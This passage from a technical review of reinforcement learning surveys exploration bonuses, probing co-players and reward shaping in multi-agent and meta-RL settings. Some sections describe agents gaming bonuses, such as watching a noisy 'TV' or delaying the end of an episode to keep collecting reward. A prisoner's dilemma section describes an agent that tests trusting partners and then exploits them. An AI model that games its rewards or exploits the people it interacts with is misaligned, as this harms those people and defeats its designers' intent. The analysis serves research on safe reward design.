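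Some theoretical work supports rewarding the change in belief. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) consider a finite set of possible worlds, each of which the agent initially gives a nonzero probability. They prove that the expected total information gain, without discounting, is always higher for a policy that reveals strictly more. The same holds for gains in a score that uses squared probabilities. The expected value of this score equals the average probability that an ideal observer gives to the truth. A reward based on probabilities, like PACE's, would therefore also have a higher expected total for the more revealing policy if the agent earned only the increases.

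Some other measures of how far a belief has moved fail the test. In an example with four hidden bits, one policy reveals all four at once and another reveals only three, one at a time. Information gain is 4 bits for the first and 3 for the second. But if the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, the first policy gets about 1.9 and the second gets 3, because each one-bit update adds 1. Viteri and colleagues' results are about the policies that maximise each reward, and don't show whether training can find them.

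### What DREAM learned

DREAM breaks the circular dependency between exploration and exploitation in both directions. The exploitation policy gets its code from the label during training, so it can practise without any exploration. The exploration policy gets its reward from the decoder, so it is rewarded for a discovery even if the exploitation policy can't use it yet. Both policies still depend on the codes, which have to become meaningful before the exploration policy can learn what to look for.

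Liu and colleagues tested this on small grid worlds where an agent has one episode to explore, then a second in which its task reward counts. In the first world, four coloured buses each lead to a different corner, and the goal is in one of the corners. The coloured buses' destinations change from problem to problem, and other, grey buses never help. An episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent loses 0.1 per step until it reaches the goal, which is worth 1.

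DREAM's agent rode three of the coloured buses and worked out the fourth's destination by elimination. In the next episode it took the right bus straight away. Without the information bottleneck, the agent also rode the grey buses and ran out of time to test the coloured ones. In another version, a map showed all the destinations, and the agent learned to read it. The bottleneck made no difference there or in the later tasks, where the labels contained nothing irrelevant.

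The comparison methods included E-RL², a version of RL² that ignores the reward from the exploration episode, and IMPORT, which also uses the labels during training. Neither did better than an agent that doesn't explore. Exploring didn't reduce the reward counted for either method, so lost reward can't explain their failure. IMPORT's result also shows that labels alone aren't enough. It could solve the task in another grid world when given the label, but it still failed to find the same information itself.

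Acting on a guess doesn't solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues calculated the best possible result for Thompson sampling, which draws one possible arrangement of the buses from its belief and acts as if it were the true one. This agent never consults the map, for the same reason that RecBayes never probes deliberately.

In the cooking task, three fridges each contain one of four ingredients, which the agent can identify only by opening the fridge. A recipe calls for two ingredients in a particular order. DREAM's agent opened every fridge while exploring and then fetched the right ingredients directly. E-RL² opened the fridges only some of the time, and its returns were 3.8 times lower, only slightly better than without exploration. DREAM also did nearly as well as possible on an arrangement it had never seen, but this is a limited test of generalisation because Liu and colleagues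 held out only one of the 64 arrangements.

The last task was set in a three-dimensional room where a sign behind a barrier named a colour. Collecting the right object of that colour gave a reward of 1, and collecting a wrong one gave −1. DREAM was the only method that learned to walk round the barrier and read the sign. The others avoided all the objects.

These results come from three training runs per method, and none of the tasks has a co-player. Liu and colleagues also gave each problem in the map task three different labels and picked one at random each time. DREAM's final performance didn't change. This check is relevant to the kitchen, where several partners can want the same dish.

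Similar rewards can work for language models that talk to people. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) trained a model to adapt to different types of user, with additional reward for conversations that made the user's type easier to predict. When this reward was based on the change in prediction accuracy, the model began to ask about the user's type in its first turn after about 10,000 training steps, and it uncovered the type much better than the baseline did. All the accuracy-based rewards also made conversations better adapted to the user.

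### Paying less for information as the run goes on

Information is usually worth more in the first episode than in the last, because the agent has more time to use it. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (Shih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents HORIZON, a method that builds this into the bonus. The game is Lux AI Season 3, in which two teams of spaceships play five matches of 100 steps each. The opponent and hidden rules stay the same for all five, so the matches form one adaptation run.

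In match $k$, the bonus is

$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \beta_1(k)\left[H_{t-1}(\theta) - H_t(\theta)\right] + \beta_2(k)\sum_{v}\left[H_{t-1}(v) - H_t(v)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for hidden settings, such as how much nebulae reduce the ships' vision, and each $v$ is a tile that may or may not give points. $H_t$ is the entropy of the agent's belief at step $t$. The weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ fall in a straight line from the first match to the fifth.

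In the kitchen example, suppose the belief goes from an even guess among 18 partners to 90% certainty about one, with the rest spread evenly, so that its entropy falls by about 2.3. If the weight fell steadily from 1 in the first match to 0 in the fifth, this drop in entropy would earn a bonus of 2.3 in the first match, 1.1 in the third and nothing in the fifth. PACE's coefficient instead falls over training and stays almost constant within a single run. HORIZON's weights start high again in every new run, so the bonus still affects the agent at the end of training.

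An entropy bonus also rewards confidence even when the belief is wrong. DREAM's reward, by contrast, increases only when the correct code becomes more probable. HORIZON reduces the risk of rewarding wrong beliefs by training its beliefs on the true values, which are available in the simulator.

Shih and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time and tested each version on 500 runs:

| Version | Matches won | Best-of-five runs won | Rise in win rate from match 1 to match 5 |
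|---|---|---|---|
| Full HORIZON | 72% | 77% | 16 points |
| Without the information bonus | 66% | 70% | 8 points |
| Without separate memories for the match and the run | 63% | 66% | 7 points |
| Without separate policies for opponent styles | 68% | 72% | 14 points |
| RL² | 64% | 67% | 10 points |

Removing either the bonus or the special memory halved the improvement over the five matches, so the agent evidently needs to store information as well as collect it. RL² improved by 10 points without a reward for information, so it did learn to adapt from task reward.

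The results come without error bars or repeated training runs. With 500 runs per version, each rise in win rate has a standard error of about 3 points from chance alone. The difference between rises of 16 and 8 points is about two standard errors, and the differences between 7, 8 and 10 could easily be due to chance.

These results are also weak evidence about probing an opponent. The bonus covers the settings and the tiles but not the opponent's style, which a separate classifier learns to recognise from labels. Removing the policies for different styles reduced the improvement by only 2 points. Most of what the agent learned during a run was probably about the map.

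### One policy to explore and another to earn

In First-Explore, Norman and Clune train an explore policy to help an exploit policy. They judge an exploratory episode by how much reward the exploit policy earns after it, without using any measure of information.

Training alternates between the explore policy and the exploit policy. The explore policy plays an episode, which is added to the context. The exploit policy then plays an episode using that context and tries to earn as much reward as it can. The program scores this second episode but leaves it out of the context, so both policies use only exploratory episodes as context.

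Norman and Clune train two policies, one to explore and one to exploit, which share a transformer and differ only in its last layer. The policies learn by imitating selected episodes. An exploit episode qualifies if it earns at least as much as every earlier exploit episode in the run. An exploratory episode qualifies if the exploit episode after it earns more than every earlier exploit episode. They compare the first exploit episode with a fixed baseline, which is zero in all three of their tasks.

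The reward that the explore policy gives up in its own episodes doesn't affect its training. In the five-episode game, if the exploit policy chooses at random among the four tailored responses, it is right a quarter of the time after either a useful probe or a useless episode, so training favours neither. As soon as the exploit policy does better than chance with the revealed type, useful probes qualify more often than useless episodes. Ordinary training doesn't start to favour probing until $q$ reaches 1/2.

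The exploit policy also gets practice at every stage, because each of its episodes follows an exploratory one. Some of the circular dependence remains, because the explore policy gets no credit for finding information that the exploit policy can't yet use. PACE and DREAM would reward finding it straight away.

After training, Norman and Clune combine the policies by exploring for the first $k$ episodes and exploiting for the rest. Without further training the networks, they try different values of $k$ on new environments and keep the one with the highest total reward, which now includes losses from exploring. In the five-episode game, one probing episode followed by four correct responses earns 4, and two probing episodes followed by three correct responses earn 3, so they would choose $k = 1$.

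The combined agent explored for two of the ten episodes in the treasure rooms with penalties and earned 2.0. Norman and Clune calculate that an agent could earn at most 1.78 by exploring perfectly for one episode and then only returning to the good objects it had found. In the bandit with the sure arm, the average reward per pull was close to zero at first and jumped almost to its maximum after about ten pulls, roughly enough to try each uncertain arm once.

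One weakness is that the explore policy is trained only for its effect on the next exploit episode. Norman and Clune give the example of someone who explores a plain over four days, starting from the centre each morning. Walking a spiral around the centre covers as much new ground on the first day as searching one quarter of the plain. But on the second day, someone who walked the spiral has to cross old ground to reach anything new, while someone who searched a quarter can start on the next one at once. Training that counts only the first day's results scores the two plans equally.

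Another limitation is that the switch is fixed, so an agent that learns everything in the first episode still explores for the full $k$ episodes. The explore policy may also do harm, because penalties during exploration don't discourage it. Norman and Clune mention a robot chef that might make dangerous mistakes while trying out a recipe.

Co-players would add a difficulty that Norman and Clune's single-agent tasks don't have. Their environments reset after every episode, so what happens in an exploit episode during training doesn't affect the environment in the next one. A co-player with a memory might retaliate in the next exploratory episode for something the agent did in an exploit episode, even though the agent's context doesn't include that episode. Training would then need co-players that forget between episodes, or a way to restore each co-player to its earlier state.

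### What the designer has to provide

All four methods use something in training that the agent won't have when it meets a stranger:

| Method | What training needs | What the agent uses afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | A varied pool of co-players with labels | One policy and its memory |
| DREAM | A label for each problem, and an episode for exploring | An exploration policy, the decoder and an exploitation policy |
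| HORIZON | The true hidden settings and tile values, and labels for opponent styles | The full network, including its beliefs |
| First-Explore | An exploit episode after every exploratory one, but no labels | Two policies and a fixed switch between them |

With PACE, a single policy decides when to probe. If PACE's bonus fades early enough, later training on task reward can correct that decision. DREAM's agent does not make this decision, because the designer sets aside the first episode for exploring. To use DREAM in a game where every episode counts, someone would have to check that the information is worth an episode's reward. First-Explore makes this check when it chooses $k$, but it compares only nonzero amounts of exploration. Its exploit policy always trains with at least one exploratory episode to work from, so it never learns to play without one.

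Labels are easy to provide in the kitchen, because the researchers wrote the partners. They are less useful if the agent meets each co-player only once in training, as it might with human players. Norman and Clune raise this objection to DREAM, whose encoder starts with arbitrary labels and has to learn from experience what each one stands for. PACE's classifier has a similar problem, since it can't use what it learns from a single run with one co-player to recognise others with different labels. Coarser labels, such as the partner's favourite recipe, would avoid this, but the designer would have to know in advance which differences between co-players matter.

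## Can a reward for probing teach the wrong behaviour?

PACE's bonus rewards an agent for detecting any difference between co-players, whether or not it is useful. Early in training, a cook that already knows its partner's recipe can still double its bonus, from 0.1 to 0.2 per step, by telling apart two partners who want the same dish but walk differently. Over 100 steps this adds 10 points, as much as a finished dish, although the distinction doesn't change what the cook should make.

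### Knowledge that no decision needs

A bonus for surprise can even reward an agent for watching noise. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, tested this with a row of eight states. The reward was at the far end, and a "TV" near the start flipped at random between two pictures. The next picture never became predictable, so with a large enough bonus for prediction errors, the agent learned to watch the TV and collected almost none of the reward. When the researchers instead rewarded the agent for improving its predictions on a fixed set of events, it learned to reach the far end.

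Better training wouldn't have helped the first agent, since watching the TV earned it the most reward. Viteri and colleagues prove a similar result for a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent chooses whether to inspect the machine. Inspecting it reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but switches off a display of random digits and colours. Over 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises a certain count-based novelty bonus skips the inspection. A discounted reward for surprise has the same effect, while a discounted reward for information gain makes inspection the best choice.

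Information gain therefore deals with noise but doesn't distinguish useful facts from useless ones. In another of their examples, the agent can read only one of two unknown bits. If both are equally uncertain, information gain is the same for either. Information gain would likewise give a cook no reason to learn its partner's recipe rather than its partner's way of walking, if it had time to learn only one.

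Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, found a stronger version of this problem. Active inference is a theory in which an agent chooses actions for both the reward and the information it expects from them. In one proof, the agent already knows enough to act well and is uncertain only about which of many observations each situation produces, but it prefers a worse action that keeps showing it new observations. If there are slightly more than twice as many possible observations as episodes, its losses grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

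One answer is to use the value of information, which counts only the reward that information makes possible. Lidayan and colleagues measure it as the return a Bayes-optimal agent can expect given its history, minus the return it could expect from the same state with only its initial knowledge. The difference is zero for information about how the partner walks. DREAM's information bottleneck approximates this measure, so its exploration policy would get no extra reward for telling apart two partners who want the same dish.

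This works as long as the task stays the same. If the same partners later shared a narrow corridor with the cook, how they walk would matter, and DREAM's code would not contain it. Kandemir and Çelikok find a similar trade-off in theory. With a fixed reward, a suitably scaled bonus for information gain has no better guarantee than a bonus based on visit counts. But if someone chooses new goals after seeing the agent's data, a bonus for general information remains reliable for all of them, while a bonus tailored to the value of particular goals can fail.

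### A bonus that changes which policy is best

A bonus for useful information can also be too large. In the version of the five-episode game where a probe offends the partner with probability 0.6, the agent earns nothing more from an offended partner. Probing then earns 1.6 on average and ordinary play earns 2, so the agent shouldn't probe. A designer might add a bonus at the end of each episode, equal to 0.2 times the probability that a classifier gives to the partner's true type. This probability is 1/4 without a probe and 1 after one, so over five episodes the bonus adds 0.25 to ordinary play and 1 to probing. The totals become 2.25 and 2.6, so an agent that maximises the total will probe every new partner and lose an average of 0.4 points of task reward each time.

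*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses given at every step can also make an agent prolong an episode. In a cooking game that ended when the first dish was served, a cook might delay serving to keep collecting bonuses, even though it already knew its partner.

Potential-based shaping avoids both problems. The designer chooses a function $\phi$, called a potential, that says how desirable a situation is, and rewards only changes in it. Lidayan and colleagues let $\phi$ depend on the whole history, so it can measure what the agent has learned as well as where it stands. They call this BAMDP shaping, after the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, a model whose states include the agent's knowledge. The added reward is

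$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

Each potential enters the discounted sum twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything between the ends cancels:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\left[\gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})\right] = \gamma^{T}\phi(h_T) - \phi(h_0)$$

The starting potential $\phi(h_0)$ is the same for every policy. If the designer sets the final potential to zero, every policy's expected return changes by $-\phi(h_0)$, so the best policy remains the best.

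In the example, let the potential be 0.2 times the classifier's probability for the true type, with no discounting. The potential starts at 0.05 and a probe raises it to 0.2, so the agent receives 0.15 in the first episode. When the potential drops to zero at the end of the run, the agent loses 0.2. An agent that never probes receives nothing until the end and then loses 0.05.

| | Task reward | Total with a bonus in every episode | Total with the potential-based bonus |
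|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 2 | 2.25 | 1.95 |
| Probing | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.55 |

The theorem by Lidayan and colleagues says that this form is both sufficient and necessary. With it, a policy that is best for the shaped reward is always Bayes-optimal for the original problem. For any bonus without this form, one can construct an environment in which it makes a worse policy the best. (The bonus may still be harmless in a particular game.)

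### What the guarantee requires

The bonus must use the same discount factor as the training objective. It must also stay out of the agent's context, so that only the training algorithm receives it. Otherwise, a bonus like PACE's, which depends on the co-player's true identity, could reveal that identity to the agent.

In a run of limited length, the final potential must be zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) also notes. If the agent in the example kept its 0.15, it would be rewarded once for becoming certain. This one-off reward is smaller than a reward in every episode, but it would still make probing the better choice if the factor were above about 0.53 instead of 0.2.

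The potential should drop to zero only at the end of the adaptation run, not after every episode. If a program treats the five episodes as separate tasks, each episode's bonuses add up to minus the potential at its start. That potential is 0.2 for an agent that knows its partner and 0.05 for one that doesn't. Over episodes two to five, the informed agent would lose 0.6 more than the uninformed one, so the bonus would discourage probing. Lidayan and colleagues make a related objection to an earlier method that cancels all of an episode's bonuses at its end, because what an agent has learned doesn't become worthless when the episode is over.

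Another complication is that the classifier changes during training. The vision-language paper reports that the guarantee survives changes in the potential, whereas *Reward-Zero* (2026) warns that bonuses based on learned representations can violate the guarantee's assumptions and bias the policy. The sum above suggests how both can be true. The terms cancel only if the program subtracts the same number it added one step earlier. It therefore has to store that number rather than recompute it with an updated classifier.

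### Safe shaping leaves the local optimum in place

Shaping that changes every policy's return by the same amount doesn't change the slope of the return. Without retaliation, the slope with respect to the probability of probing is still $4q-2$, where $q$ is the probability of responding correctly after a probe, so training would still make an untrained agent probe less.

Potential-based shaping can help when the obstacle is delay or noise. Training algorithms usually estimate later rewards with a learned predictor, which is inaccurate at first. A reward at the moment of discovery gives the algorithm a signal before the predictor has learned what the discovery is worth. But if a probe currently loses reward on average, shaping can't change that.

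The experiments by Lidayan and colleagues fit this account. In one, an agent had ten pulls on two arms, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%. Without a bonus, agents tried both arms too much early in training. Lidayan and colleagues then added a bonus equal to the number of times the agent had pulled whichever arm paid out first. Agents learned to stick with that arm even when it was the 10% arm, and never reached the best strategy. When the same count served as a potential, agents improved faster than without a bonus and still reached the best strategy. This is good evidence that the potential-based form is safe, but it comes from agents that explored too much, while the cook explores too little.

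In Mountain Car, a car has to back up one slope of a valley to gain enough speed to climb the other. When the car received a direct bonus for its distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal, because reaching the goal ended the episode and stopped the bonus. When the current distance was used as a potential instead, the car still learned to reach the goal, but no faster than without a bonus. The researchers suspect this is because the car lost the reward again whenever it rolled back. The same cancellation keeps the bonus from changing which policy is best.

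A potential based on the greatest distance the car had reached at any time in training did help. This potential carries over between episodes, so the agent keeps the reward for a new record. Lidayan and colleagues prove that such a bonus becomes harmless in time if the potential never falls and has an upper limit. The potential must eventually almost stop growing, and from then on a policy that is best with the bonus is also nearly best without it. Until then, the bonus can push the agent out of a local optimum.

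They saw the same pattern with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. An agent rewarded for each lever it hadn't tried tried more of them and then settled on the right one, while an agent rewarded for the variety of its last ten pulls kept switching between the right lever and the others. This second theorem covers learning in a single environment, and the researchers didn't test it with co-players.

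### Fading the bonus out

Most designers use a simpler remedy and reduce an ordinary bonus to zero during training. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a bonus should fade by itself as the agent learns about its environment, because a permanent one can bias the final policy. Rewards for identifying a co-player don't fade by themselves, so the designer has to set a schedule for reducing them. PACE's bonus is largest when the agent knows most, and a reward for information gain becomes available again with every new partner.

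How much harm it does to end the bonus too early depends on how often the agent already probes. Take the five-episode game without retaliation and the idealised training used earlier, with exact gradients and separate choices for probing and responding. If the bonus stops suddenly, the probability of probing falls until $q$ reaches 1/2 and then recovers:

| Share of runs with a probe when the bonus ends | Lowest share afterwards if $q$ was 0.25 | Lowest share afterwards if $q$ was 0.4 |
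|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | about 90% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 43% |
| 10% | 0.23% | 6.6% |

An agent that probes in 90% of its runs gets so much practice that it hardly needs the bonus, even if its responses are still no better than chance. But one that probes in only 10% may stop probing in real training. So a bonus may be enough if it makes probing common, even briefly.

A bonus that lasts too long leaves little time to correct habits that the task doesn't justify. In the game where partners retaliate with probability 0.6, the agent should unlearn probing once the bonus is gone. A softmax policy changes slowly when one action's probability is close to 1, so an agent that probes in 99% of its runs takes about eight times as long to fall to 50% as one that probes in 90%. PACE's agent has the last sixth of training to make such corrections in the kitchen, and no time to make them in the predator-prey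 game.

Kandemir and Çelikok prove that both kinds of error are possible when a bonus shrinks with experience. After an agent tries an action $N$ times, the error in its estimate of the action's value typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, while the information it can expect from another try shrinks like $1/N$. After 100 tries, the error is about a tenth of its original size and the expected information about a hundredth. A bonus proportional to this information soon becomes too small to make up for an unlucky early estimate. In a four-state example, the agent has at least a 1/24 chance of permanently abandoning the best action if the weight of the bonus doesn't grow with the number of episodes.

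A bonus that shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{N}$ makes the agent keep trying inferior actions for too long. If it shrinks like $N^{-1/4}$, for example, the total loss over $K$ episodes can grow like $K^{3/4}$, compared with about $\sqrt{K}$ for a well-chosen bonus. The square root of the information gain, suitably scaled, shrinks at the right rate.

These results concern an agent that learns about one environment by counting its visits, so we can't use them to work out how many million steps PACE's bonus should last. But they suggest tying the bonus to what the agent has learned instead of to the number of training steps. In the kitchen, a designer could record how often the cook visits the lower room and how often it then makes the right dish, and lower the bonus as both rise.

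### When there is nothing to reward yet

A bonus for identifying the co-player can't guide an agent that has never seen anything revealing about the co-player. Suppose a cook wanders into the lower room in 1% of its runs. After 1,000 runs with each partner, the classifier has about ten visits per partner to learn from, and many of those may have revealed little.

One could first train the classifier on games that start in the lower room, so that it learns what a carrot indicates before the cook ever chooses to go there. But those games may look different from the ones the cook later plays. Ma and colleagues train the classifier and the policy together to avoid this mismatch. A compromise would be to begin with prepared games and gradually replace them with the agent's own. One could also add a second bonus that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as HyperX's reward for unfamiliar hyper-states,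 which can lead the agent to the evidence.

An early signal can also be wrong in a way the agent's later experience never corrects. Kandemir and Çelikok study agents that learn which situations to treat as the same. Some of these agents judge a grouping by how well they can predict the next group. If a grouping merges two situations that call for different actions, the next group may be very easy to predict, and the agent then acts in ways that never reveal the mistake. In their example, every agent of this kind keeps losing reward at a constant rate.

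A cook that put all partners into a single group would predict the group perfectly and have no reason to look for differences between them. The paper's remedy is to judge every grouping by how well it predicts reward. DREAM's code also depends on reward, which gives it some protection against this problem. But early in training, when the agent can't yet cook well for anyone, distinguishing between partners may not raise the return. A strong penalty on information could then remove a distinction that the agent will need later.

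### Probes that harm someone

Norman and Clune warn that a robot chef trained with First-Explore could endanger people, because penalties hardly affect its explore policy. They point out that many environments, such as simulations, don't have this problem. For those that do, they suggest training the explore policy to avoid safety risks as well as to inform the exploit policy. They think such an agent might even adapt more safely than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, because it would start with a strong habit of avoiding danger, but they leave this to future work.

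First-Explore can limit the harm by choosing how many episodes to explore, but this can't make the explore policy more careful because that policy has already been trained.

If a probe lowers the agent's own reward, training on task reward will eventually take that loss into account, but a co-player's losses may not appear in the agent's reward at all. In the 20-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, the agent probes by defecting in the first round, cooperating in the second and watching how the other player responds. If both players cooperated in every round, each would earn 60.

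| Co-player | Agent's total after the test | Co-player's total after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 98 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 59 | 59 |
| Defects forever after one defection | 23 | 23 |

The most trusting partner loses 57 of its 60 points. It loses only three to the test itself and the other 54 to how the agent uses the result. Tit-for-tat recovers most of its loss by retaliating once. So the co-players that lose the least are the ones that make probing risky for the agent, and an agent trained on its own reward would learn to be careful with them and exploit the others.

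In a cooperative game with a shared reward, this conflict mostly disappears. If the partner in the original five-episode game receives the same reward as the agent, the partner loses 0.4 during the probe and gains 0.6 in each of the next four episodes. But this holds only if the partner stays for all five episodes. A person who leaves after the first takes the loss from the probe and gets none of the later gains.

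Potential-based shaping doesn't solve this, because it doesn't change which policy is best under the task reward. The bonus can't outweigh the co-player's losses if the task reward includes them, and it can't make the best policy account for them if the task reward leaves them out. The designer therefore has to include them in the task reward. Suppose the co-player in a prisoner's dilemma can only be an unconditional cooperator or tit-for-tat. If each point the co-player loses subtracts at least two thirds of a point from the agent's reward, testing the co-player and then exploiting it is never worthwhile, whatever the agent believes about its co-player.

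This requires knowing what the co-player loses. The designer can look that up for a programmed partner, but with people the agent may have to infer it, which could itself require probing. A general penalty for surprise, which some methods use to keep robots out of danger, might be simpler, but it would discourage harmless probes along with harmful ones. Lidayan and colleagues note that such penalties work only if surprises usually mean trouble. Surprises from probing often don't, since a probe is informative only if the agent can't already predict the response.

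## Can task reward alone ever teach an agent to probe?

If task reward alone were enough, designers could avoid bonuses and the problems they bring. It was enough in the Game of Chicken and in the three-recipe kitchen, where agents learned about their co-players during ordinary play. How well these results generalize to other games depends largely on what the agents had to give up to get that information.

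### Exploring without a bonus

Rentschler and Roberts argue that an agent trained only to maximise reward will explore if the environment stays the same long enough for early discoveries to be useful later, the agent remembers what it found, and training credits its actions with rewards from later episodes.

To test this, they fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. The agent always took the action with the highest estimate. One task was a bandit with three arms, each giving a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise. The other was Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes, where reaching the goal after $t$ steps earns $1/t$. After each episode, the task changed with probability $1/n$, so each version lasted $n$ episodes on average. The scores below are scaled so that random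 play gets 0 and an oracle gets 1.

| Change to the standard set-up | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| None (30 episodes, 1,024 tokens of memory) | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 episodes on average | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 episodes on average | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 episode | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| 256 tokens of memory | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 64 tokens of memory | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| No credit for later episodes | about the same | 0.41 |

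The agent needed both a lasting environment and a memory, but some of the drop in the shorter versions was unavoidable. If the bandit changes after every episode, whatever the agent learns about an arm is out of date before it can use it. Thompson sampling also scored no better than chance there.

The third condition was not necessary in the bandit. Rentschler and Roberts compare their agent's behavior to Thompson sampling, which acts on a random guess drawn from its beliefs. They think a language model's value estimates behave a little like such guesses, because they depend on accidental details of the record. Their agent did choose more randomly at first and became more consistent as it gained experience. An agent like this tries different arms without having learned that trying them is useful. The researchers call this pseudo-Thompson sampling and say they have no theory to support it.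 Whatever the mechanism is, it was a poor substitute for credit for later rewards in Frozen Lake.

### What exploring cost the agent

Exploring sacrificed little reward in both tasks. No arm has a guaranteed reward, so at first all three look equally good and the agent loses nothing by trying one. In Frozen Lake, falling into a hole earns 0, the same as never reaching the goal. The agent gives up reward only if it already knows one route and looks for a shorter one. For example, if it knows a six-step route and there is also a four-step route, it loses 1/6 in an episode spent looking. The shorter route then gains 1/12 in each later episode, which makes up the loss after two episodes.

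These results therefore don't contradict Norman and Clune's. Their RL² agents also explored well when trying an uncertain arm lost no reward on average, and mostly stopped exploring when another arm gave a guaranteed reward of 0.5.

Rentschler and Roberts used deep Q-learning to train their agent on recordings of random play, which also helped. Deep Q-learning credits an action with the value of the best action that can follow it. This would avoid the problem in the five-episode game, where poor responses make a probe look worse than ordinary play. Q-learning learns a separate value for each response to each revealed type. One random response in four earns 4, so the learned value of the right response is 4, and the probe gets the same value. The agent can therefore come to prefer probing before it has responded well on purpose.

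This works only if the random games contain enough probes followed by the right response. A probe that takes six exact moves would almost never appear in them. Actions must also get credit for reward in later episodes. Without that credit, a probe in the five-episode game is worth 0, while ordinary play is worth 0.4. This dependence is harder to see in the bandit, where every pull can earn reward as well as information.

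One could test this account by adding an arm to Rentschler and Roberts' bandit with a guaranteed reward slightly above the average of the other arms. The agent should still explore if later episodes count. If they don't, it should mostly pull the guaranteed arm, unless pseudo-Thompson sampling has a stronger effect than it did in Frozen Lake.

### Reading an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma

Weis and colleagues also trained agents by having them play half of their 100-round games against another learning agent and half against a simple opponent drawn at random. Five numbers describe a simple opponent: its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they faced.

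The researchers trained agents with two methods. A2C is a standard policy-gradient method that learns from the game's reward. PPI also trains a network to predict how games will continue, first training it on games between simple opponents. The agents learned to cooperate with each other under both methods, across ten training runs.

The agents stopped cooperating when the researchers removed the need to work out who the opponent was. They ended up defecting against each other if they received the five numbers describing a simple opponent, received a signal that they were facing another learner, or had trained only against another learner. The agent in the extortion experiment also learned to adapt within a single game, after training only against simple opponents, so training for reward evidently taught these agents to infer how an opponent played.

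Information is easy to get in this game because every round reveals the opponent's move. The agent must still cooperate at least once to see how its opponent reacts to cooperation, but with the payoffs used earlier, doing so loses at most 2 points in that round. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation gains 2 points in every remaining round, or up to 198 in total. An untrained agent that plays at random will also see most of the four outcomes within a few rounds, so it doesn't have to learn to probe before encountering them.

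Simple opponents also rarely retaliate for long, because they remember only the previous round. After a round in which the opponent defects and the agent cooperates, the opponent's chance of cooperating next is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Only about 1% of opponents have a chance so low that an agent that keeps cooperating should expect to wait more than 99 rounds for them to cooperate again. The training pool therefore contains almost none of the permanent retaliation that can make a trial defection so harmful.

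All this is good evidence that task reward can teach an agent to interpret its opponent's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that task reward can teach an agent to probe, because an agent could get the same information while trying to score well in each round.

### AdA and its curriculum

DeepMind's AdA (Adaptive Agent) is an earlier and much broader example of adaptation learned through meta-RL. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares it with human players on 30 hand-designed tasks absent from its training. Both improved with repeated attempts, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly as the humans, particularly over the first few attempts.

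AdA trained on a curriculum of tasks chosen to suit what the agent could already do. Norman and Clune expect a curriculum to help exploration and exploitation improve in turn. The agent first learns to use information it comes across by accident, which makes simple exploration worthwhile. Better exploration then gives the agent more information to use. In the five-episode game, a curriculum could raise $q$, the probability of responding correctly after a probe, above 1/2 before the agent meets a task where it must give up reward to probe.

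However, AdA may never have needed to give up reward. Norman and Clune point out that, according to its creators, the agent always maximised its return in the current episode instead of the total over all episodes. They suspect that AdA did well because its tasks didn't require it to give up reward, although they haven't tested this. The comparison with humans also used only the score on the last attempt, so it leaves out any reward lost earlier. The agent in this comparison had trained alone, although the DeepMind team trained a separate agent on a mixture of cooperative and single-player tasks.

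### Which episodes count

An agent trained on task reward may probe more or less depending on how its designers weight the episodes. LaMer, Jiang and colleagues' method for language models, discounts each further attempt by a factor of 0.6. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to games with opponents in *MAGE* and tried to make the last episode the one that matters.

MAGE does this by rewarding improvement. If $R_n$ is the reward in episode $n$, the agent receives $R_n - R_{n-1}$ at the end of that episode, with $R_0$ set to zero. Over three episodes, these differences add up to $R_3$. But Yang and colleagues also discount later episodes by 0.6, so the return for an action at the start of the run is

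$$R_1 + 0.6\,(R_2 - R_1) + 0.36\,(R_3 - R_2) = 0.4\,R_1 + 0.24\,R_2 + 0.36\,R_3$$

The first episode therefore keeps 40% of the total weight. (This assumes that each difference enters the return once, as in LaMer. One can also read the printed formula in a way that changes the other two weights, but the first remains 0.4.)

A three-episode version of the earlier game shows the effect of these weights. The payoffs per episode are still 0.4 for ordinary play and 1 for a correct response after a probe.

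| What training counts | Weights of the three episodes | Probing pays if $q$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last episode | 0, 0, 1 | 0.40 |
| All episodes equally | 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 |
| LaMer with a factor of 0.9 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 0.63 |
| MAGE with a factor of 0.6 | 0.4, 0.24, 0.36 | 0.67 |
| LaMer with a factor of 0.6 | 1, 0.6, 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Only the episode in which the agent acts | 1, 0, 0 | never |

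With the factor of 0.6 that both studies used, MAGE makes probing easier to learn than LaMer does, but harder than it would be if every episode counted equally. An untrained agent responds correctly a quarter of the time, so training discourages probing in every row of the table. Even if only the last episode counts, a random response earns less in that episode than ordinary play, so probing loses no reward only if the agent can return to ordinary play afterwards.

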